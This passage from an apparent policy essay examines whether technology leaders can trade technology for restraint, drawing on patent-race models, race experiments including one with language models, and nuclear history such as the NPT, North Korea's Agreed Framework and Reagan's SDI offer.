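Courts make all of these arrangements easier. Hasson assumes that a licence is binding and finds that the two firms do best with only a fixed fee, a single payment that would be risky without enforcement. Patent law lets the owner reveal a method and still stop others from using it beyond the terms of the licence. Courts can even compel sharing. A 1956 antitrust settlement required IBM to license its patents to competitors, and IBM continued to do so after the requirement expired in 1961.

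A treaty can define a breach and authorise inspections, but its members must punish cheating themselves. Stafford and Trager suggest that an international institution could make agreements easier to reach and help to organise sanctions. It would also keep the leader's offer valuable by limiting the spread of the technology through other channels. For wealth transfers, an institution might hold the leader's money from the start and release part of it each year. As long as the leader could not seize the fund, it could not stop the payments once the laggard had fallen behind.

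### Do rewards encourage states to make threats?

People have long worried that rewarding restraint will encourage new programmes. Volpe (2018) recounts that in 1975 American intelligence officials observed that several allies had used the prospect of building nuclear weapons to demand concessions from Washington. The Central Intelligence Agency expected this to become more common. Volpe judges in the dissertation that the prediction was right, citing Pakistan, North Korea, Libya and Iran.

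States may use an existing programme to bargain, but Volpe argues that they rarely seek the technology to make bomb material merely as a bargaining chip, because it is costly and risky to acquire. Japan took eight years to get its first enrichment centrifuges running with foreign help, and Iran took seventeen years under tighter controls. A threat made too early can also backfire. In 1975, South Korea tried to bargain with little more than contracts for French equipment. The United States threatened to reconsider the whole security relationship, and South Korea cancelled its purchase of a reprocessing plant.

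Rewards could still be decisive for a state that had other reasons to start a programme. Suppose that a programme costs 20 and has a 30 per cent chance of provoking a response that does another 10 in damage and rules out a deal. Otherwise, the state gets a deal worth 25. It would expect to lose 5.5, so the reward alone does not justify starting. If the programme also brings civilian benefits worth 8, the state expects to gain 2.5. With those benefits but no reward, it would expect to lose 15 and would stay out. Volpe observes that states pursue several nuclear aims at once, which suggests that such mixed cases are common.

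States that already have programmes may also hold out for the more generous late deals that Bas and Coe describe. This cannot happen in Spaniel's basic model, because the state can build at the same cost at any time and so gains nothing by waiting.

Leaders can make programmes more expensive, which reduces the reward for threatening to build. In the butter-for-bombs example, raising the cost of building from 8 to 12 lowers the necessary concession from 42 to 38, and at a cost of 20 or more the state gets nothing for its threat. Export controls on sensitive equipment work partly this way. This approach protects less well against a technology that a state can start pursuing cheaply or in secret.

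Spaniel's basic model and Stafford and Trager's model each include only two states, so they leave out how a deal affects other states that are watching. A leader that expected to face many potential laggards might refuse a bargain that was worthwhile in itself, because granting it would force the leader to concede more in the next one.

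## Do competitors who learn they are behind stop racing?

A leader would not need to offer a laggard anything if the laggard gave up as soon as it learned how far behind it was. Economists who study patent races, in which firms compete to be first to an invention, have predicted for decades that laggards will do this. Some scholars of dangerous technologies expect certain laggards to take greater risks instead, so telling them how far behind they are could make the race more dangerous.

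### Giving up

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) presents the starkest case for competitors quitting when they are behind. In the simplest version of its model, two firms become more likely to make a discovery as they gain experience. Either firm could make a profit alone, but both would expect to lose money if they kept racing until one succeeded. Under these conditions, even a tiny head start for one firm makes the other drop out.

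Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm needs four years of experience before it can expect to profit from racing an active rival to the end. A firm with a one-year head start reaches that point when its rival has only three years. From then on the leader will stay in the race whatever the rival does, so the rival would lose money by continuing and has to quit. The rival foresees this, so it quits at the start and saves three years of spending.

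The follower quits even though it might have won, since research is partly luck. It stays in only if it has some chance of becoming the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two situations in which it has that chance. If research has several stages, a lucky breakthrough may carry the follower into the next stage first. If each firm sees its rival's work only after a delay, the follower can overtake before the leader responds. As that delay shrinks to zero, the follower again quits at once. In this model, openness discourages laggards because it lets the leader watch for a challenge, so the laggard's research has to be visible as well as the leader's.

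Harris and Vickers (1987) reached a milder conclusion in *Racing with Uncertainty*. In their main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both ease off as the gap widens.

States may be harder to discourage than firms. A firm that leaves a patent race saves its research budget and loses only its chance of the prize, but a state that leaves may still suffer from its rival's victory. In the 1983 model, a head start decides the race only because racing to the end would be unprofitable for two firms. If two states are so hostile that each would rather race to the end than concede, a head start drives neither of them out.

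Some firms also fail to behave as these models predict. Doraszelski (2003) cites the race to sequence the human genome, in which Celera Genomics started behind when it challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998. The project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and worked much faster during 1999, but Celera completed a draft in 2000 and, in Doraszelski's account, won. Celera was behind in progress but had a faster sequencing method, so a leader that judged it by its progress alone would have wrongly concluded that it could not compete.

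### Gambling

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and colleagues model states that can respond to being behind by taking risks. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, and its level rises by chance over time. In every period it can wait or try to use the technology. If it tries, it can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version that it understands better. A state at the third level has mastered the technology and can use it safely. Winning is worth 0 to a state, a disaster is worth −1, and a rival's victory is worth −e, where e is enmity.

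The table shows what can happen when a state makes one attempt. The risks of disaster come from one of the paper's illustrations, and the chance that nothing happens is within the model's range for that illustration.

| State making the attempt | Wins | Causes a disaster | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level behind, using its most powerful version | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| Level with the leader, using an equally powerful version | 12% | 1% | 87% |

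The laggard in the top row is more than five times as likely to cause a disaster as to win, but it may still try. Suppose the leader will win if the laggard does nothing, and enmity is 0.95. Trying gives the laggard a 2 per cent chance of gaining 0.95 and an 11 per cent chance of losing a further 0.05. The expected gain of 0.019 exceeds the expected loss of 0.0055, so it tries. If enmity were 0.8, the expected gain would be 0.016 and the expected loss 0.022, so it would wait.

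A hostile laggard can also be too weak to gamble. If its attempt had only a 0.5 per cent chance of winning, it would wait even with enmity at 0.95. In all these cases, an attempt is worthwhile if enmity, multiplied by the chance that the attempt settles the race through either victory or disaster, is greater than the chance of disaster. Stafford and colleagues use the same product to state their result, although their exact threshold also depends on how the leader behaves and how fast knowledge grows.

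Catching up makes the hostile laggard less dangerous, because it can then compete without using a technology it barely understands. Suppose both states keep trying, the leader uses the safer version in the bottom row, and neither state's knowledge changes. The race then ends in disaster about 46 per cent of the time if the laggard is one level behind, and about 8 per cent of the time if it has caught up. But catching up raises the risk with friendly or very weak laggards, which wait until then to compete.

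Giving a little technology to a state that cannot compete could turn it from a laggard that waits into one that gambles, while giving it a lot might carry it past that stage. Stafford and colleagues warn that greater openness could raise risk dramatically by allowing incapable laggards to become capable. Their model suggests that other countries could deal with a reckless laggard either by helping it catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard stops competing. However, they caution against treating this as general advice and think that reducing enmity might be more effective.

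Sharing safety methods can backfire too. In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3 and the laggard waits as long as the most powerful version of its technology has at least a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If safety research lowers that chance to just below 17 per cent, both states start using their most powerful versions at every stage, and the overall risk jumps. Bitter rivals are more likely to use the technology whether or not it is safe, so a given safety improvement is more likely to help them.

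The results still hold if the model is changed so that a disaster mainly harms the state that causes it, or so that more than two states compete. With three states, a race between two leaders and one laggard can be safer than a three-way tie or a race with a single leader, if enmity and the laggards' technology are both moderate.

But no state in the model can quit, so a laggard that waits stays in the race and keeps learning. Stafford and colleagues expect that if laggards could quit, effort and corner-cutting would peak when a laggard was about to do so, because a little more of either would matter most then. If they are right, the states closest to giving up are also the most dangerous, and a leader that shared just enough to weaken a rival's hopes might provoke it.

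### What people do in experiments

Several economists have tested the discouragement prediction by paying people to compete in simple races. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), pairs of players raced to reach a fixed level of knowledge. In each round they could invest nothing, a little or a lot, and each player knew the other's progress. According to the theory, a player who is two or more steps behind should invest nothing, the leader should then invest only a little, and players who are level should both invest a lot.

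The players roughly followed this pattern, investing most when they were level, less when ahead and least when behind. They came closer to the theory in the second half of each session. Those who started behind also won least often. A follower that invested nothing could start again in the next round, so stopping was not permanent.

Kassab and Xie also let knowledge spill over, so that each player gained an extra unit of knowledge if both invested in a round. Players invested more in the round after they received an extra unit. The spillover was automatic and mutual, unlike a deliberate gift from a leader, but the result suggests that sharing knowledge with a laggard that is still racing may encourage it to continue.

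The evidence from other experiments is mixed. Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and followers did not drop away as the model predicts when the gap widened. Kassab and Xie describe another experiment, by Silipo, in which players could choose their research investments jointly. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, and partners tended to split up as they neared the finish. A deal between a leader and a competitor far behind would have to overcome both tendencies.

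Players in these patent races could save money by easing off, but they could not gain speed by cutting corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which players could cut corners to gain speed but could not save money by easing off. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each running a company in a technology race. In every round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more right away.

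The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. Unsafe choices increased the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. For a player who always chose Unsafe, that chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent to be more careful than those facing 60 per cent, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, which they measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not. In the 10 per cent group, which they added later, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent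 of the time.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The strongest pattern was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, after adjusting for the player's first-round choice (p = 0.048). Without that adjustment, the estimate was smaller and could more easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.113).

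The link also depends on the player's previous choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed: those further ahead were more likely to choose it again. In simpler analyses that assume the same effect in all situations, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe choices. One explanation is that players who often choose Unsafe get ahead by doing so. The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

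The rules of the game may also explain part of the pattern. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe and collect the higher payment at no risk, even without being desperate. Players who were level also had a strong reason to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. If one switched to Unsafe for a single round, that player would win outright and expect to earn about 99 points.

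Players in this experiment could not leave the race, so it could not test whether those who fell behind would rather quit. A player's setback also harmed no one else. A lagging government may be able to ease off, quit or cut corners in a way that endangers its rival, and none of these experiments offered players all three options.

In August 2026 a team that included both researchers published *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a version with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in place of people. The models did not all respond to falling behind in the same way. In races with three to five players, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading. When the instructions gave the company a risk-loving executive, the figures were 50 per cent when last and 63 per cent when leading.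 The researchers suspect that this reversal, too, arose because companies that took more risks had moved into the lead.

The models may also not have followed the game well. Pham and colleagues checked one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22 per cent of the time. A player that loses track of the race cannot respond sensibly to being behind, so the study is weak evidence about how governments would behave.

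### The missile gap, Sputnik and South Africa

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their 2023 model with historical cases, sorted by the size of the gap and whether the states knew it. They treat the missile race as dangerous, with a large hidden gap, and the space race that followed the Soviet satellite Sputnik as dangerous, with a small known gap. They classify South Africa's nuclear programme as safe with a small hidden gap, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as safe with a large known gap. Each combination has only one example, and the three races fit their categories poorly.

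The Soviet news agency announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957, and the first two Sputniks soon followed. According to a history published by the CIA (1975), these events prompted an intelligence estimate that the Soviet test programme had an extremely high priority, and the missile-gap controversy began with that estimate. American officials then argued for years about how many missiles the Soviet Union had. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, spy satellites began to narrow the range of estimates in August 1960, but proof that no missiles were hidden in unexplored parts of Siberia came only in late 1961.

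In September 1961 American intelligence agencies sharply reduced their estimate of Soviet ICBM strength to between 10 and 25 launchers (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). Emery-Xu and colleagues count 4 missiles, but both figures are far below the hundreds that the US Air Force had expected.

The United States thought it was behind and built faster, which contradicts the prediction that competitors who are behind become discouraged. But it was the richest country in the world and was actually ahead. Its reaction shows how a strong state may respond when it wrongly believes it is losing, but is little evidence of how a state that cannot compete would respond.

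Sputnik and the missile race were also connected. The rocket that launched Sputnik was the same type as the first Soviet ICBM, and American analysts took the satellites as evidence about missiles. The launches proved that the Soviet Union could build a large rocket but not how many it had, so a real, public demonstration contributed to a false belief about the number. A leader that shared a sample of its technology to show its strength could mislead a laggard in the same way.

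Sputnik does fit the idea that a state speeds up when it learns that it is slightly behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, gave the American satellite project Vanguard new importance after Sputnik. Vanguard's rocket exploded on the pad in December 1957, but an Army team used a different rocket to launch the first American satellite in January 1958, four months after Sputnik.

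The failed launch embarrassed the United States but did not endanger other countries, so the case is better evidence about speed than about shared risk. It also shows why losing a race may not end a competition. After the Soviet Union won the race to launch a satellite, the United States competed for later goals in space, including the Moon.

South Africa is the weakest of the three cases. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that it developed nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. They argue that because its rivals did not know how far it had got, its progress did not set off a race. They call the first weapon thermonuclear, but South Africa built simpler fission bombs.

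The programme was not entirely secret either. In 1977 a Soviet satellite detected a test site in the Kalahari Desert, and both superpowers pressed South Africa to call off the test. More importantly, South Africa does not seem to have been close behind any capable leader, since no neighbouring state was close to building a bomb and the superpowers were decades ahead. If no other state was able to race, the programme's secrecy cannot be what prevented a race.

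### Does the leader slow down?

In the 2023 model, much of the benefit of disclosure comes from the leader taking more care once it learns that its rival is weak. The Manhattan Project is a good test of whether leaders do this, because fear of Germany was a major reason the United States set out to build atomic bombs.

Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail. They say it comes from a letter to President Roosevelt, but they cite a magazine from 1947, and Roosevelt died in 1945.

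The United States learned in late 1944 that Germany was far from building a bomb, when an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos captured papers in Strasbourg. The Manhattan Project still continued at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left at the end of the year because he thought the work no longer had a purpose, but almost all his colleagues stayed. They tested the bomb on 16 July 1945, about ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

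Fear of a German bomb can therefore explain why the project began and moved quickly at first, but not why its leaders went ahead with the test. By then they had other reasons to hurry. The United States was still at war with Japan, some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union, and the project had become enormous, with spending that Emery-Xu and colleagues put at 0.4 per cent of American GDP by 1944. In the model, leaders take risks only because a rival might win. Real leaders may also have other reasons, which remain even after they learn that a rival is weak.

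The American missile programme did not stop in 1961 either. After the new estimate, Carl Kaysen, an adviser to President Kennedy, asked whether the planned American force was too large, since the plans rested on exaggerated Soviet numbers. He also worried that a large force would encourage a Soviet build-up. The history website Weapons and Warfare reports that his arguments had limited effect, and that a meeting in November set the number of American ICBMs at 1,200.

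This was still far below what some commanders wanted. Gresham, a military writer, reports that the Strategic Air Command had pressed for 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times as many as the United States eventually built. Better intelligence may have helped civilian officials resist such demands, though cost was also a good reason to resist them. Because the United States was largely building more of an existing weapon, this case is also a less direct test of the model than the Manhattan Project.

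The new information may have had a greater effect on the Soviet Union. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy secretary of defense, announced that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones. Both sides now knew who was behind, and each knew that the other knew. The following year the Soviet Union secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, from which they could reach the United States. Many historians believe it did so partly to make up for its shortage of ICBMs, although it also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion.

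The Soviet Union in 1962 resembles the hostile but fairly capable laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which accepts a risk of shared disaster to avoid losing. The American estimate that revealed how few ICBMs it had also confirmed its strength in medium-range missiles, which gave it the means to take such a risk. It also kept building ICBMs, and by the early 1970s it had more of them than the United States.

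## Has trading technology for restraint worked before?

In March 1963, President Kennedy told reporters that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the think tank CSIS, opens with this forecast. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Many scholars give part of the credit to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without the bomb promised not to acquire it and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

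The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest historical match for the bargain that Stafford and Trager describe, and they use it as their case study. One large difference is that five states had already built the bomb when the treaty opened for signature in 1968. Stafford and Trager treat this as a simpler version of their model, in which the leader wins immediately. The treaty therefore cannot show whether a leader would share technology with a rival that might still beat it.

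### How the treaty came to promise technology

By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that nuclear states should not pass weapons technology to anyone else, but they initially offered nothing in return. Other governments objected that this would divide the world permanently into nuclear haves and have-nots. The objectors included allies of the superpowers and several countries that American intelligence had judged in 1958 could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers particularly wanted these potential nuclear states to sign. The two superpowers revised the draft treaty from the second half of 1967, and the United Nations General Assembly approved the final version in June 1968.

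Article III of the treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to let the IAEA check that they are not building any. The inspections must not hamper members' economic or technological development. Article IV of the official text, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, commits all members to facilitating "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Members that are able to help must also cooperate in developing nuclear energy elsewhere, "with due consideration for the needs of the developing areas of the world".

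These promises are much looser than an exchange of one old discovery for each new one. Article IV sets no amounts or dates, so a supplier can refuse a particular sale and still claim to have kept its word. It also singles out developing countries, most of which were far from being able to build a bomb, while the superpowers worried more about industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan.

States had reasons besides technology to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article VI commits members to negotiate on disarmament, and some states could rely on an ally's nuclear protection. CNAS (2026) describes the treaty's central bargain as restraint in exchange for progress towards disarmament, without mentioning technology. *Into the bargain*, a dissertation on the negotiations from 1958 to 1970, lists scholars' other explanations, including American and Soviet dominance and the easing of tension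 between the two countries. A state's signature is therefore weak evidence that technology persuaded it.

### Was it meant as a trade?

In a 2014 article that Stafford and Trager discuss, Swango argues that the United States did not see the treaty as a trade of this kind. It did not think that a state's giving up the bomb obliged it to help that state, and it was willing to share nuclear technology with some states that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of technology was essential to winning over the states that would have to go without the bomb, and that Swango also describes these states demanding something in exchange for joining.

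Both sides can be right, since Swango describes what the United States intended, while Stafford and Trager describe what other states demanded. But a demand does not make an agreement self-enforcing, because a state that can buy reactors without making the promise has little to lose by breaking it.

Research on suppliers supports Swango on this point. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation that pairs of states signed between 1950 and 2000. He found strong evidence that suppliers use such agreements to strengthen useful relationships, and very little evidence that concern about the spread of nuclear weapons determines who gets help.

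After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers tightened the terms of their nuclear assistance by making it conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements (Gibbons, 2019, *Supply to Deny*). Gibbons uses case studies of governments' decisions to argue that offering technology was an effective way to persuade states to join. Indonesia, Japan and Egypt all joined partly to get Western nuclear technology. Case studies like these can show what officials considered, but not how many members would have stayed out without the offer.

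The condition also works only while suppliers agree on it. Egypt has since turned to Russia for reactors and has not accepted the IAEA's most demanding inspection agreement. CNAS judges that the United States is losing its ability to use nuclear sales and assistance to discourage the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Did the help make bombs more likely?

India is the best-known example of a country that used civilian help to become a nuclear power. In 1955 Canada agreed to supply India with a 40-megawatt research reactor, and in 1956 the United States supplied 21 tons of heavy water for it. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the reactor's design was ideal for producing weapons-grade plutonium. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. It used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 device, which it called a peaceful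 nuclear explosive.

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) tested whether sensitive nuclear assistance makes states more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Kroenig counted assistance as sensitive if it was help designing or building a weapon, significant amounts of weapons-grade material, or help building plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel. His data cover 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, with one record per country per year. Nine countries acquired the bomb in that period, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance.

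Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates how much each factor changes the risk that a state without the bomb will acquire it in a given year. After adjusting for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other factors, he found that sensitive assistance raised the risk by 711 per cent, to about eight times what it would otherwise have been. The estimate is imprecise because there are so few cases, and Kroenig's standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 28 times. Industrial capacity had an even larger estimated effect. States that made their own steel and could generate enough electricity had about 31 times the risk of other states.

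Most recipients still did not build a bomb. Kroenig lists twelve, and nine of them, including Japan, Brazil and Algeria, had no nuclear weapons by 2000. North Korea tested one in 2006.

Kroenig's definition of sensitive assistance excludes scientific exchanges, research reactors and power reactors, which make up much of what Article IV promises. He therefore counts India as having built the bomb without sensitive assistance, although its plutonium came from a reactor that Canada supplied. A government that relied on the same distinction would have judged the reactor safe to share.

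*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) studied this broader category of civilian help and found that even training nuclear scientists or supplying research or power reactors makes a state more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. Fuhrmann's 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*, develops the argument. Stafford and Trager also cite Brown and Kaplow (2014), who found a similar pattern in the IAEA's own technical assistance, which is awkward for a proposal modeled on the IAEA.

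*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (*International Security*, 2017) takes the opposite view of civilian energy programmes, even though it counts seeking a bomb, as well as acquiring one, as proliferation. A country with power reactors has more trained engineers, but it also has more inspectors on its territory and more to lose if suppliers stop selling it fuel. Four critics, including Kroenig, responded to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) cites that exchange as part of a serious debate about whether the IAEA system has done more harm than good.

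### The states that ask for help

States that want a bomb have a special reason to seek nuclear assistance, so assistance can look dangerous even when it has no effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 states want the bomb and that 40 per cent of those start a weapons programme whether or not anyone helps them. The other 80 never start one. If 15 of the 20 states that want the bomb receive civilian assistance, and so do 20 of the other 80, then 6 of the 35 recipients (17 per cent) start a programme, compared with 2 of the 65 non-recipients (3 per cent). Recipients are more than five times as likely to start a programme, even though the assistance had no effect.

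Kroenig's data suggest that recipients were indeed unusual. States that had received sensitive assistance were in a long-running rivalry in 76 per cent of their yearly records, compared with 27 per cent for other states. He therefore matched each of these records with the most similar one he could find from a state without assistance, which narrowed the gap to 77 against 74 per cent. The estimated effect of assistance then rose to more than 1,200 per cent. But matching can correct only for differences that appear in the data, and the data do not record whether a government privately wanted a bomb.

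Kroenig also separately estimated the effect for the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, all of which presumably wanted the bomb. Among these, sensitive assistance raised the risk by 338 per cent instead of 711. A lower figure would be expected if the recipients' own desire for the bomb explained part of the original effect, but both estimates are too imprecise to prove that it did.

Scholars can also draw opposite lessons from the same country. Stafford and Trager list Egypt among the states that civilian assistance helped keep from developing nuclear weapons. Kroenig cites Egypt as a state that failed to get the bomb because nobody would help it enough, after the Soviet Union and China turned it down. Yet his own list of recipients includes Egypt, for French help with plutonium in 1980.

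The treaty's own effect is even harder to measure, since a state with no interest in nuclear weapons gives up nothing by joining. Fuhrmann found that members were less likely to start a weapons programme, but CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that studies of this question have reached different results. Assistance could make a bomb easier to build, while the conditions attached to it could make building one riskier. The clearest evidence of harm concerns technology directly useful for making weapons, which a leader following Stafford and Trager's approach would not share. But a supplier can easily misjudge which technology is directly useful, as India's reactor shows.

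### Did the treaty show who could not compete?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a device before 1967, which was public knowledge. Every other state could join on the same terms, regardless of its ability to build nuclear weapons. Industrial countries such as Sweden and Japan joined alongside countries with no nuclear industry, so membership revealed little about what a state could do. Stafford and Trager quote a 2004 United Nations report estimating that at least 40 states could build nuclear weapons at fairly short notice if the treaty's restraints no longer applied. The treaty has therefore restrained many states that could have competed, as well as those that could not.

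Refusing to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty revealed more about a state's intentions than joining did. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. Argentina and Brazil joined only in the 1990s, after changing nuclear policies that had worried other governments. In these cases, refusal suggested that a state wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. But joining was a poor sign of restraint, since Iraq, Libya and North Korea all joined and later worked on nuclear weapons in secret.

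Under the treaty, each member without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and facilities, and IAEA inspectors compare the declaration with records, measurements and camera footage. For the first two decades, inspectors concentrated on what states had declared. Iraq secretly tried several methods of enriching uranium while under inspection in the 1980s, and inspectors learned the extent of that work only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

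North Korea shows both the value and the limits of inspection. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Samples from the site indicated that it had done so several times. Inspectors could therefore tell that the declaration was incomplete, but not how much plutonium was missing. North Korea might already have had enough for a bomb, or it might still have needed years to produce it. An offer based on the capability gap would have required knowing the missing amount.

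### North Korea's frozen reactors

The dispute over the missing plutonium grew into a crisis. In 1993 North Korea announced it would leave the treaty, and in 1994 it unloaded used fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs. The American government considered a military strike but negotiated instead. On 21 October 1994 the two countries signed the Agreed Framework, which is probably the clearest example of a government trading reactor technology for a halt to a particular weapons programme.

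According to the official text, North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its existing reactors, which were well suited to producing plutonium. The United States would arrange the construction of light-water reactors, which are less convenient for making weapons. These would have a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts and a target date of 2003. The United States would also arrange deliveries of 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first new reactor was complete, so the deal combined shared technology with something close to a wealth transfer.

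The two governments arranged the steps so that neither had to trust the other much. North Korea did not have to finish dismantling its old reactors until the new ones were complete, so it could resume its programme if the deliveries stopped. This preserved its threat, much as a steady supply of discoveries does in Stafford and Trager's model. The Americans would not deliver the key nuclear components until North Korea had fully complied with its inspection agreement, which meant accounting for the plutonium it had already produced.

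The freeze lasted eight years. Inspectors stayed at the main site, Yongbyon, and the reactor there produced no new plutonium. But construction of the promised reactors fell far behind schedule, and workers did not pour the concrete for the first one until August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea had begun pursuing another way to make a bomb, which the inspectors at Yongbyon could not see. According to Kroenig, Pakistan first gave it sensitive assistance, including help with enriching uranium, in 1997.

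In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea about uranium enrichment, and the United States and its partners soon stopped the oil deliveries. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. It then extracted plutonium from the stored fuel and tested its first bomb in 2006. Stafford and Trager's agreement relies on the threat to end cooperation. In this case the threat failed to prevent a breach, and carrying it out made the immediate danger worse, because the frozen plutonium programme was much closer to producing a bomb than the secret uranium programme. But continuing the deliveries would have shown North Korea that it could cheat and still receive oil.

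The Agreed Framework probably delayed North Korea's arsenal by years compared with what would have happened without a deal. But it did not end the programme, and it did little to help the United States judge how far the secret part had got. North Korea got the offer because it already had a working reactor and the fuel for several bombs, so this is not an example of compensating a state that could not compete.

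### The shield that Reagan offered to share

President Reagan made a much more ambitious offer to a much stronger rival. In March 1983 he announced research into defences that could destroy ballistic missiles in flight, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). He later said the United States would share these defences with the Soviet Union. According to the American record of the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he proposed that both countries eliminate their ballistic missiles over ten years, after which either could deploy defences. He promised to share the American system so that both would have insurance against cheating or an attack by someone else.

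Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, replied that he could not take the promise seriously. He said the Americans would not even share oil-drilling equipment, automatic machine tools or dairy machinery. Reagan answered that he would give up the project if he thought its benefits could not be shared. Gorbachev insisted on limiting research to the laboratory for ten years, Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

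Gorbachev had good reason to doubt Reagan's promise to share the system. The United States and its allies had restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet Union for decades, and Reagan had tightened the restrictions. A leading state that withholds ordinary machinery will struggle to convince a rival that it will later give away its most valuable military system. Sharing the system might also have shown Soviet engineers how to defeat it, which would have given a future president a strong reason to break the promise.

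The promise was even less believable because the Soviet Union would have had to give up the missiles that could overwhelm a defensive system before it received one of its own. By the time the United States was due to share, the Soviet Union would have had less power to make it do so. Wealth transfers can fail for the same reason. A small early transfer might have made the offer more believable, and would at least have tested whether the American government was willing to deliver.

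Trager gives a more successful example from the Cold War. He writes that the United States developed electronic locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation, and shared the technology with the Soviet Union. A lock on a Soviet warhead makes an accidental war less likely without making a deliberate Soviet attack more effective, so the Americans had little reason to withhold the technology. Missile defence was harder to share because each side wanted it partly to gain an advantage over the other.

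### When a leader refuses to share

Export restrictions like those Gorbachev complained about are the subject of the model by Camacho and colleagues. Its two countries have equal amounts of labour to divide between arms and consumer goods, but the leader's better technology lets it produce more. If there is peace, each consumes the goods it has made. If there is conflict, all the consumer goods go into a common pool, and each country takes a share equal to its share of the arms:

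leader's share = leader's arms / (leader's arms + laggard's arms)

The technology is dual-use, so any improvement raises a country's ability to produce arms and consumer goods equally. If conflict is certain, a laggard with less than a third of the leader's technology puts everything into arms, because it can gain more by seizing goods than by making them. If its technology improves slightly, it produces more arms but still no consumer goods, which leaves the leader worse off. Above a third, the laggard starts making consumer goods as well, and further improvements benefit both countries.

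The table shows what the model's equations imply for a leader that must give the laggard either all of its technology or none.

| Laggard's technology, as a share of the leader's | Leader's payoff without sharing | Leader's payoff after sharing | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.64 | 0.50 | Blocks |
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.50 | Blocks |
| 20% | 0.42 | 0.50 | Shares |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.50 | Shares |

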